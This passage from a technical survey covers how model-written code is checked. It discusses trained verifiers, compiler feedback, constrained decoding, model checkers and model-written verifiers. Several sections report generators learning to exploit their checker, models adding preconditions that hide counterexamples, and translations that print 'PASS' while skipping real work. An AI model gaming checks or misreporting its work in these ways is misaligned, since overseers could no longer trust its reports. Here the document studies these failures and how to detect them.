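A trained checker can also provide the reward when a developer trains the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces many answers, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no exact checker can judge directly. Like a program, a proof can fail because one step conflicts with another far away.

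Training began with the verifier. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier listed apparent problems in a proof and predicted its score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the expert's score.

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that scores a flawed proof correctly, even if every problem it lists is invented. Invented problems would be particularly harmful in a two-model system, because the corrector would try to fix them and leave the real fault in place. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

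Next they trained the generator, which started as a copy of the verifier. For each problem it wrote a proof and an assessment of that proof, and the reward for a correctly formatted answer was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}.$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high only if the generator predicted that score and its reasons satisfied the meta-verifier. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that rates the proof as fundamentally flawed and explains why receives 0.24, while one that rates it as perfect receives 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Shao and colleagues added the assessment because the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

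As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used further checks to test whether the problems it reported were real. If these checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a real problem, they labelled the proof correct. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

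The final model wrote and checked its own proofs. For the hardest problems it kept a pool of candidate proofs and stopped early if one passed all 64 checks. The same model made every check, so the checks were not independent, but experts also marked the resulting proofs. They judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Self-checking can therefore work well after training that specifically rewards it, though it takes a great deal of computation.

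### When the generator learns to please the checker

A generator trained this way learns to write drafts that the checker accepts, which can include faulty ones. Suppose that on some task 60% of a model's drafts are correct, 35% have faults that the checker catches and 5% have faults that it misses. If training removes only the drafts that the checker rejects, the checker will accept every remaining draft, but 8% of them will be faulty. On a harder task, where 1% of drafts are correct and 5% have faults that the checker misses, the checker would again accept every draft after the same training, but five out of six would be faulty.

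A loop that runs after training can drift in the same direction, as Bayat and colleagues found with their Code Agent. That drift ends with the task, but drift learned in training stays in the model. False alarms can also do harm, because the generator learns to avoid sound code that the checker flags. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator may become overly cautious or adopt a stylised way of writing.

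They have not measured how far this happens, and say there is no clean way to measure it directly. The best measurement from these systems concerns the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, which also learned from an imperfect reward. Its analyses scored 0.85 when the reward depended only on the predicted score and the format, and 0.96 once the reward also covered the reasons. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, part of the increase could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than writing better analyses. A panel of experts could mark the analyses from before and after the change to show how much they improved.

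One remedy is to keep retraining the checker on the generator's newest drafts, as Shao and colleagues did, so that it can learn to recognise faults it used to miss. Another is to use different checkers for training and for daily review. OpenAI does this partly because the two jobs need different settings. A training checker can tolerate more false alarms, and it can use information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. A checker kept out of training can also help detect when the generator has learned to exploit the training checker. This has probably happened if the training checker accepts more and more drafts while the other checker does not. It is better to use a checker from another model family for this comparison, because one from the same family may miss the same faults.

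If a rule has an exact checker, the reward can come from that checker instead. A correct count of stream uses will detect every violation, however long the generator trains against it. But the generator could still get the reward by leaving out an operation the program needs, so the reward must also depend on tests of what the program computes.

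## Compiler feedback after and during generation

A compiler can supply error messages as well as rewards. For a formal rule such as Rust's borrowing rule, these messages are the strongest alternative to a second model, because the compiler applies the rule exactly and reports which lines conflict. The generator then repairs the code itself. A system can run the compiler on the finished draft, or it can provide feedback while the generator is still writing, before more code depends on the mistake.

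Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compare these options on the Rust function that strips a header from a message. This is a slightly shortened version:

```
fn format_message(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &text[..SIZE];
    text.drain(..SIZE);
    let urgent = header.starts_with("HIGH");
    let lines = text.lines().count();
    format!("{urgent} {lines}: {text}")
}
```

The function breaks the borrowing rule because line 4 uses the slice borrowed on line 2 after line 3 has deleted that part of the string.

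### Feedback on the finished draft

In the simplest method, the model writes all seven lines and then the system runs the compiler. The compiler reports that line 3 changes `text` before line 4 uses the reference from line 2. The system adds the draft and the error message to the prompt, and the model tries again. It can fix the function by changing line 2 to `let header = text[..SIZE].to_string();`, which makes `header` an independent copy.

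*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measured how much such a loop helps with C, a language whose compiler enforces far fewer rules. It tested 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 699 small tasks, once without the compiler and once with it. With the compiler, each model had up to five attempts at a task and received the compiler's errors after each failure. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 92.0% to 99.9%. Most of the benefit came by the third attempt, much as in Arimbur's experiment with test feedback.

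Qwen 3 4B had the largest gain, from 18.0% to 97.4%, but probably little of it came from repair, because the model's first and second attempts had almost no text in common. Many failed outputs in the study contained either no code or code in another language, usually Python. The compiler's message may just have prompted this model to write a C program.

The effect on correctness is much less clear. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 in each setting. With the compiler, 16 were correct, and without it, 12 were, a difference that could easily be luck. Outright failures fell from 26 to 14 with the compiler, mostly because more programs were partly correct.

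Feedback on a finished draft also arrives late. If the model makes a mistake about a data structure on line 10, it may write another 200 lines that depend on that mistake. The compiler then reports dozens of errors with a single cause, and the model has to identify which error to fix.

### Blocking tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing invalid code. Whenever the model draws a token, a program called a completion engine checks whether the text so far, including that token, could still become a valid program. If it couldn't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. Any program the model finishes this way is valid, provided the engine's checks are correct. An ordinary compiler can't make these checks because it rejects nearly every unfinished program.

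Early engines enforced only a language's grammar, such as matching brackets. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that also enforces types in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In the paper's tests, about 6% of compilation errors were grammatical and the rest were type errors. For example, suppose `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires text, so the call can't end there. The engine searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to continue that way. CodeLlama 34B passed the number directly when it wrote freely, but added `.toString()` when the engine blocked that.

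Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming problems. When the models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, compilation errors fell by 75.3% on one benchmark and 52.1% on another. Correctness improved less. In relative terms, pass@1 rose on average by 3.5% for new functions, 5.0% for translations and 37.0% for repairs of programs that had failed to compile. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on new functions. The median time per task rose by 39% to 52%.

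Some errors remained because the models never finished. In one case, CodeLlama tried to call a sorting function on a number, and the engine blocked it. The model switched to `.toString()` and then kept adding calls to the same expression until it ran out of time or tokens.

No such engine exists for Rust, but the message function shows what one would do. It would let the model write as far as `let urgent = header`, because `header` could still be the start of a longer name, such as that of a function further down the file. A dot would end the name and make it refer to the variable. No valid program begins that way, so the engine would block the dot. The model would get no explanation and couldn't go back to line 2 to copy the header, so it would have to extend `header` into a longer name that it had no reason to write.

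An engine for the affine rule would have the same weakness, because it could block the second use of a stream but couldn't let the model go back and add the copy. Constrained decoding therefore guarantees that the program follows the rule, but the model can't follow it in the most natural way.

It also needs the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. And someone has to write the engine, which for Rust would mean reimplementing parts of the compiler that total more than 600,000 lines of code.

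### When the engine rejects valid code

The engine that Mündler and colleagues built doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid programs. Their evaluation largely hides this because they used the engine only to replace programs that had failed to compile without it. A program that doesn't compile can't be correct, so replacing it couldn't lower the score. Each replacement was also a second attempt at the task, which may account for part of the gain.

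In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same six models with the engine switched on for every program. They repeated each run ten times and stopped any program after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. The table gives their results at the lowest temperature on the TypeScript version of HumanEval.

| Model | Correct, free | Correct, constrained | Compiled, free | Compiled, constrained |
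|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

Every model wrote fewer correct programs with the engine, and four of the six also wrote fewer programs that compiled. The engine almost never allowed a model to finish an invalid program, but it often left the model unable to finish at all.

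One problem was that the engine doesn't allow a program to call a function before defining it, though TypeScript does. A model solving a task about palindromes began a call to `isPalindrome`, which it had not yet defined. After the letters `is`, the engine allowed only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program was valid but wrong. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into an endless loop. The engine would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints.

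These are false alarms. They do more harm in constrained decoding than in a two-model system, because constrained decoding forces the generator to write something else.

Biagiola and colleagues also found that constrained decoding works well when the engine accepts every valid program. For TOML, a simple format for configuration files, this kind of engine raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Removing features from the engine lowered correctness by as much as 97%. For TypeScript, they instead trained the models to write code that the existing engine accepts. This raised Qwen's constrained score to about 77%, below the 82% it reached without constraints.

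The two TypeScript studies are compatible. An incomplete engine can help with a program that has already failed to compile, because there is no working program to break, but it does harm if it is applied to every draft. A system could run the real compiler first and use the engine only for a second attempt.

### Compiling an unfinished program

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose generative compilation, a method between these two. It checks unfinished text, as constrained decoding does, but it uses the real compiler and lets the model start again with an error message.

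The main component is a small program called a sealor, which turns an unfinished program into a complete one. When the model has written the dot after `header` on line 4, the sealor produces roughly this:

```
fn format_message(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &text[..SIZE];
    text.drain(..SIZE);
    &header;
    hole()
}
```

The placeholder `hole()` represents a value of whatever type the function should return, so it causes no error of its own. The sealor keeps a reference to `header` because anything the model writes after the dot will use that variable. The compiler rejects this program for the same conflict as before. The system then maps the positions in the error message to the model's own text and prompts the model to restart. The model never sees the placeholder. In the paper's example, the model then copies the header on line 2, which constrained decoding could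 not have allowed.

A sealor should above all avoid false alarms, because rejecting a promising partial program makes the model discard good code. Missed violations matter less, since a later check or the final compilation will catch them. Constrained decoding must catch every violation, because it can't undo a token once the model has written it. This makes generative compilation much easier to build. The Rust sealor takes about 5,000 lines of code and leaves the real analysis to the compiler.

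Checking unfinished code can still raise false alarms. Suppose the model is halfway through a loop and has just given away a value that the loop uses on every pass. Rust would normally reject this because the value would be missing on the second pass, but the model may replace it a few lines later. The sealor therefore ends the unfinished loop with a command that stops the program, so the compiler doesn't consider a second pass. The system also ignores errors about unknown functions until the file is complete, since the model may define them further down.

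The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove two properties for a small formal version of Rust. The sealor never causes the compiler to reject a partial program that has a valid continuation, and the check catches every violation when the model has just completed a statement. For the full language, they give an informal argument for each construct and rely on tests.

The compiler runs while the model continues to write, so the model doesn't have to wait after each token. The method needs only the text as it appears, so it also works with closed models.

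### Results on two Rust tasks

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.3 Codex and several open-weight models. The models translated C libraries into Rust, file by file, and wrote small programs using Rust libraries whose interfaces had recently changed, so the models' knowledge of them was likely out of date. With feedback only after a draft was finished, a model had up to 20 rounds on translation and 15 on the library task. With feedback during writing, up to ten of those rounds could be early restarts, and the rest used feedback on the finished draft.

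The first two rows of the table average all seven models and both tasks, with equal weight for each combination.

| | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile, average | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Correct, average | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Did not compile, Opus 4.8 on translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Correct, Opus 4.8 on translation | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

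Compiler feedback on the finished draft raised average correctness by 33 percentage points, and feedback during writing added another 3.5. Two results account for two-thirds of that 3.5-point gain: GLM 5.2 rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the library task, and Kimi K2.7 rose from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation. The average gain across the other twelve combinations of model and task was only 1.3 points. The smallest model, Qwen 9B, solved fewer library tasks with feedback during writing (41.7%) than without it (48.3%).

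Code that compiles can still be wrong. With compiler feedback during generation, 97.4% of Opus 4.8's translations compiled but only 62.3% passed the tests, so more than a third compiled but behaved incorrectly. The compiler can't detect, for example, a loop that stops one item too early. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model can bypass the borrow checker with unsafe blocks, though the prompts in this experiment forbade them.

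The researchers deliberately chose difficult tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 could solve about 80 of the 100 translation tasks in the original benchmark without any feedback, and the experiment used the other 20. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday Rust programming, but they show that an exact gate isn't enough by itself. Even after many rounds of accurate error messages, a fifth of the programs on average still didn't compile, because the models couldn't make the repair. The experiment didn't include a second model as a checker, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse with the same number of calls.

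Early feedback has a clearer advantage in speed. Compared with no feedback, feedback after generation added an average of 233 seconds per task, while early feedback added 135. With early feedback, Qwen 9B's average time on translation fell from 879 to 357 seconds because it no longer completed files that could never compile. The time hardly changed for Opus 4.8, which needed few restarts.

To find out how early the method detects errors, the researchers replayed 961 faulty files as if a model were writing them. In the median case, the method reported the error three lines after its location in the finished file, while ordinary compilation reported it 89 lines after, at the end of the file. The method's reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 errors instead of 13.8. In one run, Opus 4.8 created a certificate object inside a function call and kept a reference to it, although Rust discards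 such temporary objects at the end of the statement. The system stopped the model on the fourth line of a 32-line function. On the next attempt, the model stored the object in a variable first, and the program was correct.

Over the first few restarts, more programs compiled with feedback on finished drafts than with feedback during generation, because each report on a finished draft covered every error in the file. Feedback during generation took the lead from the fourth restart onwards. A system that allows only two or three rounds may therefore gain little from this more complicated method. Weaker models also tended to write the same faulty beginning again after an early message, which resembles the anchoring that Verma observed in repairs.

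### Learned checks on unfinished text

A sealor and a compiler together approximate what Botta and colleagues call a process verifier. For a set A of valid strings, a perfect process verifier V gives each partial string s the value

$$V(s) = 1 \ \text{ if some continuation } s' \text{ makes } s s' \text{ a member of } A, \qquad V(s) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

For a rule without a compiler, a developer could train a model to estimate V. Botta and colleagues show how much such a check could save with a deliberately simple example. Suppose a model writes D bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is valid. If the software checks only complete strings, it needs $2^D$ attempts on average, and each attempt takes D calls to the model. If it checks every bit with a perfect process verifier, it needs two calls per position on average, because half of the draws are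 correct. The expected totals are

$$D \cdot 2^D \quad \text{and} \quad 2D.$$

For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

The example exaggerates the benefit for real programs, because a competent generator doesn't guess blindly. The process verifier may also be impossible to build. For the knapsack constraint in the hardness theorem, a perfect verifier would have to decide whether the remaining weights can still reach the target, which is as hard as the original problem.

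Even a perfect process verifier changes which valid strings the model tends to write. Suppose a model writes three random bits and the only invalid string is 111. The seven valid strings should each appear one time in seven. A verifier that checks each bit accepts 11, because a 0 can still follow, and then forces that 0. The string 110 therefore gains the probability of 111 and appears a quarter of the time, while each of the other valid strings appears an eighth of the time. The TypeScript engine did something similar with `isNaN`, leading the model to a valid program that was wrong.

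### Backtracking

Botta and colleagues also let the software erase text, so the model can correct a mistake that began before the latest token. When the verifier rejects the latest token, the software removes the last B tokens, rewrites those positions using the most probable token each time, and then resumes normal sampling. It can do this at most Q times per text. The idea is that by the time a mistake becomes visible, the model has often already written something unusual, and models make more mistakes after unusual text.

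They first tested this on strings of 32 round and square brackets, which must all match. This is a global constraint, since a closing bracket may have to match an opening one at the other end of the string. They trained a small model to write such strings and collected 441 beginnings after which it had made an error. Their verifier was a single layer of weights that took the model's internal activations as input. When the model continued from these beginnings in the normal way, 33.1% of its strings were valid. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, 92.1% were valid. Shorter backtracks helped less, and four backtracks of two tokens each reached 51.8%.

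The results on the hard beginnings overstate how well the method works, because the verifier had been trained on most of the same errors. On 10,000 new beginnings, four backtracks of four tokens reduced the number of invalid strings from 240 to 179. This reduction of about a quarter is useful but much smaller than the one on the hard beginnings.

A more realistic experiment used the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama to write test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. The score was the share of requested tests that were correct and distinct.

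| Check during writing | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Random verdicts | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Exact rules for this task | 0.719 | 0.022 |

Backtracking at random didn't help, so any gain must come from the verdicts. The trained verifier did almost as well as exact rules, which suggests the generator was the limiting factor. But the gain over using no check is only slightly larger than its standard error, so these figures alone don't establish that the verifier helps. The evidence is stronger when the model samples more randomly and makes more mistakes. At a temperature of 1.2, the verifier raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440. All the tests use one very simple function, so they don't show that a learned verifier could track ownership or memory through a real program.

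Too much backtracking lowered the score. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four reduced it to 0.622, below the result with no checking. As with a corrector, each unnecessary rewrite gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Backtracking also worked better when the verifier triggered it only after estimating a less than 10% chance that the text was still sound. Raising that threshold to 50% lowered the score from 0.714 to 0.676.

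A verifier that judges every token is more likely to reject a correct program when the program is long, because each token is another chance to make a mistake. If it rejects one correct token in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a correct program of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of passing every check.

Small errors can also accumulate when the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give the example of strings made from the letters *a*, *b* and *c* that are valid if they contain no *c*. A correct sampler would use *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier's score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the software chooses *a* about 52.4% of the time. Few people would notice this in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 would contain about 5,240 *a*'s, when correct sampling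 would nearly always produce between 4,900 and 5,100.

Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this effect with random backtracking. At each step, the procedure may add a token or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on both the model and the verifier. If the verifier overrates a token, the procedure is more likely to erase it later, so the errors partly cancel. If an exact test can judge complete strings, the procedure converges to the right distribution even though the scores for partial strings are wrong. It produced more accurate distributions than simpler methods on bracket strings and Python test cases, but backtracking takes extra steps.

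## Dividing the work between models and exact checks

The Rust compiler can check the borrowing rule without help because everything it needs is in the program text. Other exact tools need information that the code doesn't state, such as what a function may assume about its input. A language model can often infer this information, and the tool can then do the check. The result doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone, but it can still be worthless if the inferred information is wrong.

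### Inferring what a function requires

A bounded model checker is an exact tool that searches for an input that makes a program break a rule within a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the input and the steps leading to the violation. It often can't analyse a large program all at once, so *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks one function at a time. In its system, BMC-Agent, a Claude Sonnet model writes a contract for each function, and a model checker, usually CBMC, which checks C programs, gives the verdict on each check. NLForge relies on contracts too, but its language model also gives the verdict.

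This is a simplified version of their main example:

```
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] + 256u*p[1] + 65536u*p[2] + 16777216u*p[3];
}

uint32_t item_count(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 8) return 0;
    return read_u32(buf + 4);
}
```

The function `read_u32` combines four bytes into one number without checking that all four exist. BMC-Agent would check it in five steps:

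1. A model reads the function and its callers and proposes a precondition, here that `p` is not null. It also chooses which faults to look for, how many passes through each loop to follow, and which called functions to include in full.
2. An ordinary program sets up the check with arbitrary inputs that meet the precondition. The model checker finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four readable bytes, so reading `p[3]` goes out of bounds.
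3. The system uses the model checker again to test whether any caller could pass such a pointer. `item_count` can't, because it returns early when the buffer has fewer than eight bytes.
4. A model proposes a stronger precondition, that the four bytes starting at `p` are readable. The model checker tests whether the known callers always meet it.
5. The model checker analyses `read_u32` again and finds no violation. When it checks `item_count`, it can use the contract in place of the code of `read_u32`.

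If a caller could pass a bad pointer, a model would write a small program to trigger the fault from the highest available entry point. The system would compile and run it to see whether the fault occurs. A model would then judge whether the situation could arise in real use or depends on something like an impossible hardware state.

Without step 4, a model could make any counterexample disappear by adding a precondition that excludes it, much as a model can satisfy Verus by assuming what it should prove. In an experiment on 600 functions, BMC-Agent ran 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 of the proposed changes. But the test covers only the callers in the project. `read_u32` is a public function, so outside code could still pass it a short buffer. Whether that counts as a defect depends on the function's contract with its users, which the model checker cannot determine.

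### Confirmed defects

The strongest evidence for BMC-Agent comes from Linux drivers. Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes based on its findings, and by 23 November 2026 the maintainers had accepted 14 of them into the main version of Linux. Many of the defects violate global constraints. For example, one driver left a clock running when the device failed to resume, the same kind of mistake as returning early without freeing memory. BMC-Agent found the defects, but the researchers reviewed each report and wrote the patches themselves.

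They also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects by reading the source code. This is weaker evidence because most of those confirmations are their own.

BMC-Agent was tested on VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by a language model. CBMC produced 3,670 counterexample records, which BMC-Agent reduced to 43 reports. Manual review confirmed 21 of them (49%). For comparison, FM-Agent, in which a model judges whether code meets its contracts, produced 120 reports, of which 20 (17%) were confirmed defects.

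The two systems found mostly different faults. Six of FM-Agent's confirmed reports concerned documented behaviour or the order of operations, such as a sound driver that reports success after part of the playback has failed. BMC-Agent had no confirmed reports of this kind but found more memory and arithmetic errors. Replacing the model's judgement with a solver made reports more reliable but left unchecked some rules that a model could apply.

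The models also made the exact tool more useful. On 29 Linux driver programs with known faults, CBMC alone found 10 and BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC, found 18. Every program in that test was faulty, so the test could not measure false alarms. On 27 smaller programs that CBMC could mostly handle alone, the two had identical results, finding all seven faults, proving 18 of the 20 sound programs correct and leaving two undecided.

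In another test, on 47 VibeOS functions, the full system found 11 confirmed defects. It found 2 of them when it used fixed settings instead of ones chosen by a model, and only 1 when it skipped the final judgement of whether a counterexample is realistic. This comparison favours the full system because the researchers counted only defects it had already found. A full check took about 85 seconds per function on average and cost an estimated $0.15.

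### What a bounded check leaves open

When BMC-Agent reports that a function is clean, the result covers only executions within the bound. Suppose an array has room for 100 items and a loop writes one item per pass without checking for space. The loop first writes past the end of the array on pass 101. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues followed loops for up to 64 passes, too few to reach this error. A high enough bound would catch it, but the check would take longer.

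A clean result also depends on the contracts and on which checks the model enabled. If the model didn't enable the check for integer overflow, a clean result doesn't rule out overflow. It is still much better evidence than a model's assessment that the code looks safe, because the search is exhaustive within those limits.

Proof tools can remove the limit on loop passes, but they require more input from the model. In *ProofWright* (2025), an agent adds annotations to GPU kernels and a verifier checks them. The verifier proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the model-written kernels on the easiest level of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU tasks. The other 26% aren't necessarily faulty, because the proofs often failed on array indices that were too complicated for the verifier.

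*LARK* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean on ten kernels from widely used software. Nine passed. In the tenth, one thread reads a memory cell while another thread in the same block writes to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the output is always correct and no test of the output can reveal the conflict. LARK's pipeline rewrites each kernel before checking it, and in nine of the ten cases this changed the meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit. A fault that appears only with very large indices could therefore go undetected in the original.

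### When the model supplies the facts

An exact tool can also check a model's argument. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model explain its verdict on a piece of code, then turned the explanation into formal claims. For the verdict to be trustworthy, two things must hold:

$$\text{code} \Rightarrow \text{claims}, \qquad \text{claims} \Rightarrow \text{verdict}.$$

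Their system caught six of the eight cases in which the model misjudged whether two programs were equivalent. It also validated 13 of 20 explanations of uninitialised variables. But it tested only whether the claims supported the verdict, and they left checking the claims against the code to future work. If the model's output included the false claim that line 90 uses a copy of a stream rather than the original, the argument could pass even though the program breaks the affine rule. A fixed program that extracts the uses from the code would avoid this problem, but for the affine rule it would also make the model's argument unnecessary.

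A similar gap appears when one model writes both the program and the specification. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement for robots: a model turns an instruction into a task specification and control code, and a solver checks that the code meets the specification. If the model leaves a requirement out of both, the solver won't detect the omission. The paper partly addresses this by making the robot explore when information is missing, for instance by checking whether a drawer is open before assuming it is. Software for office work can't always explore so easily, but it can at least get the specification from a different model or a person.

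### Checks written by a model

If no exact tool exists for a rule, a model can write one. The program takes little compute to run, and people can read and test it before relying on it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this on 222 tasks, which involve calling software tools, changing records in simulated services or fixing code. For each task, a model received the instruction and the environment and wrote a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution.

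The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden solutions, 4,993 in total. Of these, 1,566 were valid, including many that differed from the standard solution. The other 3,427 were invalid and included deliberate attempts to exploit gaps in a check. The table shows five of the 19 models.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
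| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, and no model's verifiers accepted more than 70.2% of valid solutions. Some valid solutions did not pass because the verifier crashed or gave no verdict, but for every model, at least 57% of the valid solutions that did not pass were explicitly rejected.

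For the nine models with detailed records, 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In separate runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, depending on the settings. From the published shares, the remaining verifiers seem to have rejected only about 2–4% of valid solutions. An average acceptance rate of two-thirds is therefore misleading, because it mostly reflects good verifiers for two-thirds of the tasks and useless ones for the rest.

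The benchmark's main score can be read as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (d − f). GPT-6-astra scored 62.1 out of 100. If 30% of drafts on every task were faulty and the system replaced each rejected draft once, a verifier with this score would raise success from 70% to about 83%. A verifier that rejects everything would produce no gain, because it replaces sound and faulty drafts alike.

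Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements that the model had invented. In a banking task, GPT-6-astra's verifier had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tested the verifier on its own sample solution, which didn't include the query. Even that test didn't pass, because the model had used up its allowance of trial runs, but it submitted the verifier anyway.

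Running each verifier on one solution known to be correct would expose any verifier that rejects everything. Yin and colleagues recommend this kind of test, along with others that vary details the task doesn't specify, but they didn't measure how much it would help. A correct solution may not be available for a task nobody has solved yet.

A fixed rule about programs, such as the affine rule, is easier to handle because one checker can check every STeP program. A team needs to test that checker only once, on some correct programs and on copies with planted violations. VerifierBench required a new verifier for each task, so its results may be too pessimistic for rules of this kind.

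Checks from established benchmarks can be faulty too. The researchers began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original checks or answer keys had defects. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the check counted skipped tests as passed.

### What a model catches after the tests pass

A program can compile, run and report success without doing its job. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) found many apparent examples when models translated scientific programs between three systems for parallel computing. An automatic check accepted a translation if it compiled, ran without an error and didn't print a word indicating failure. A model then reviewed 999 translations using the original program and the output. The automatic check had accepted 700 of them, and the model marked 117 of those as wrong.

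The largest group, 31 translations, contained placeholders instead of the real computation. One only filled its output with zeros. Another 28 had numerical errors, and 25 skipped the program's own validation, one of which still printed "PASS".

These verdicts have had little confirmation. All of them came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also written a third of the translations. Shen and colleagues give one example with concrete evidence for each named type of failure, but they report no systematic human review. They also note that the model never accepted a translation that the automatic check had rejected. This is weak support, because the model was instructed to fail any output with an explicit sign of failure.

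The reviewer showed no sign of favouring its own work. Among translations that had passed the automatic check, it rejected 24% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, 15% of GLM-5.2's and 11% of Kimi K2.7 Code's. It could still have missed errors that it tends to make itself. A person could test the reviewer's accuracy by checking a random sample of the 117 rejections and of the 583 translations that passed both checks.

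The experiment also makes a model seem more necessary than it is, because the automatic check didn't compare the translation's output with the original program's. That comparison would probably have caught the all-zero output and many of the numerical errors.

Some shortcuts pass even a proper comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a benchmark task that multiplies matrices and then applies further steps. Because of a quirk in those steps, the result is always zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is therefore correct on every input, but it is useless for measuring how fast a model can make matrix multiplication. The paper's system calculates the shortest time the full computation could take and flags any kernel more than 10% faster. It also gives a reviewing model a description of the expected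 work, so the model can judge whether the kernel does it.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) uses a model in a similar way to look for dummy kernels, which do nothing while other code produces the answer. The model reviews a program only after the program passes a set of fixed rules. This order saves model calls and prevents the model from accepting a program that breaks those rules.

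Rules stated only in words are easier to check when divided into narrow questions. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) does this for phone agents that handle electricity bills. One rule is that the agent must quote a payment plan before creating it. For each check, the paper specifies the amount to look for, the acceptable error and the relevant part of the call. A model and a conventional program agreed on 99.1% of 744 such checks.

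This doesn't mean either was 99.1% accurate, since both could make the same mistake. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, including those of another model, the model was right in 7 and the program in 8. The program's errors all came from misinterpreting speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity. The models sometimes overlooked evidence or contradicted themselves. A comparable question about code would be whether one function treats a duration as seconds, which is much narrower than whether the program is correct.

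### Memory, registers and cost

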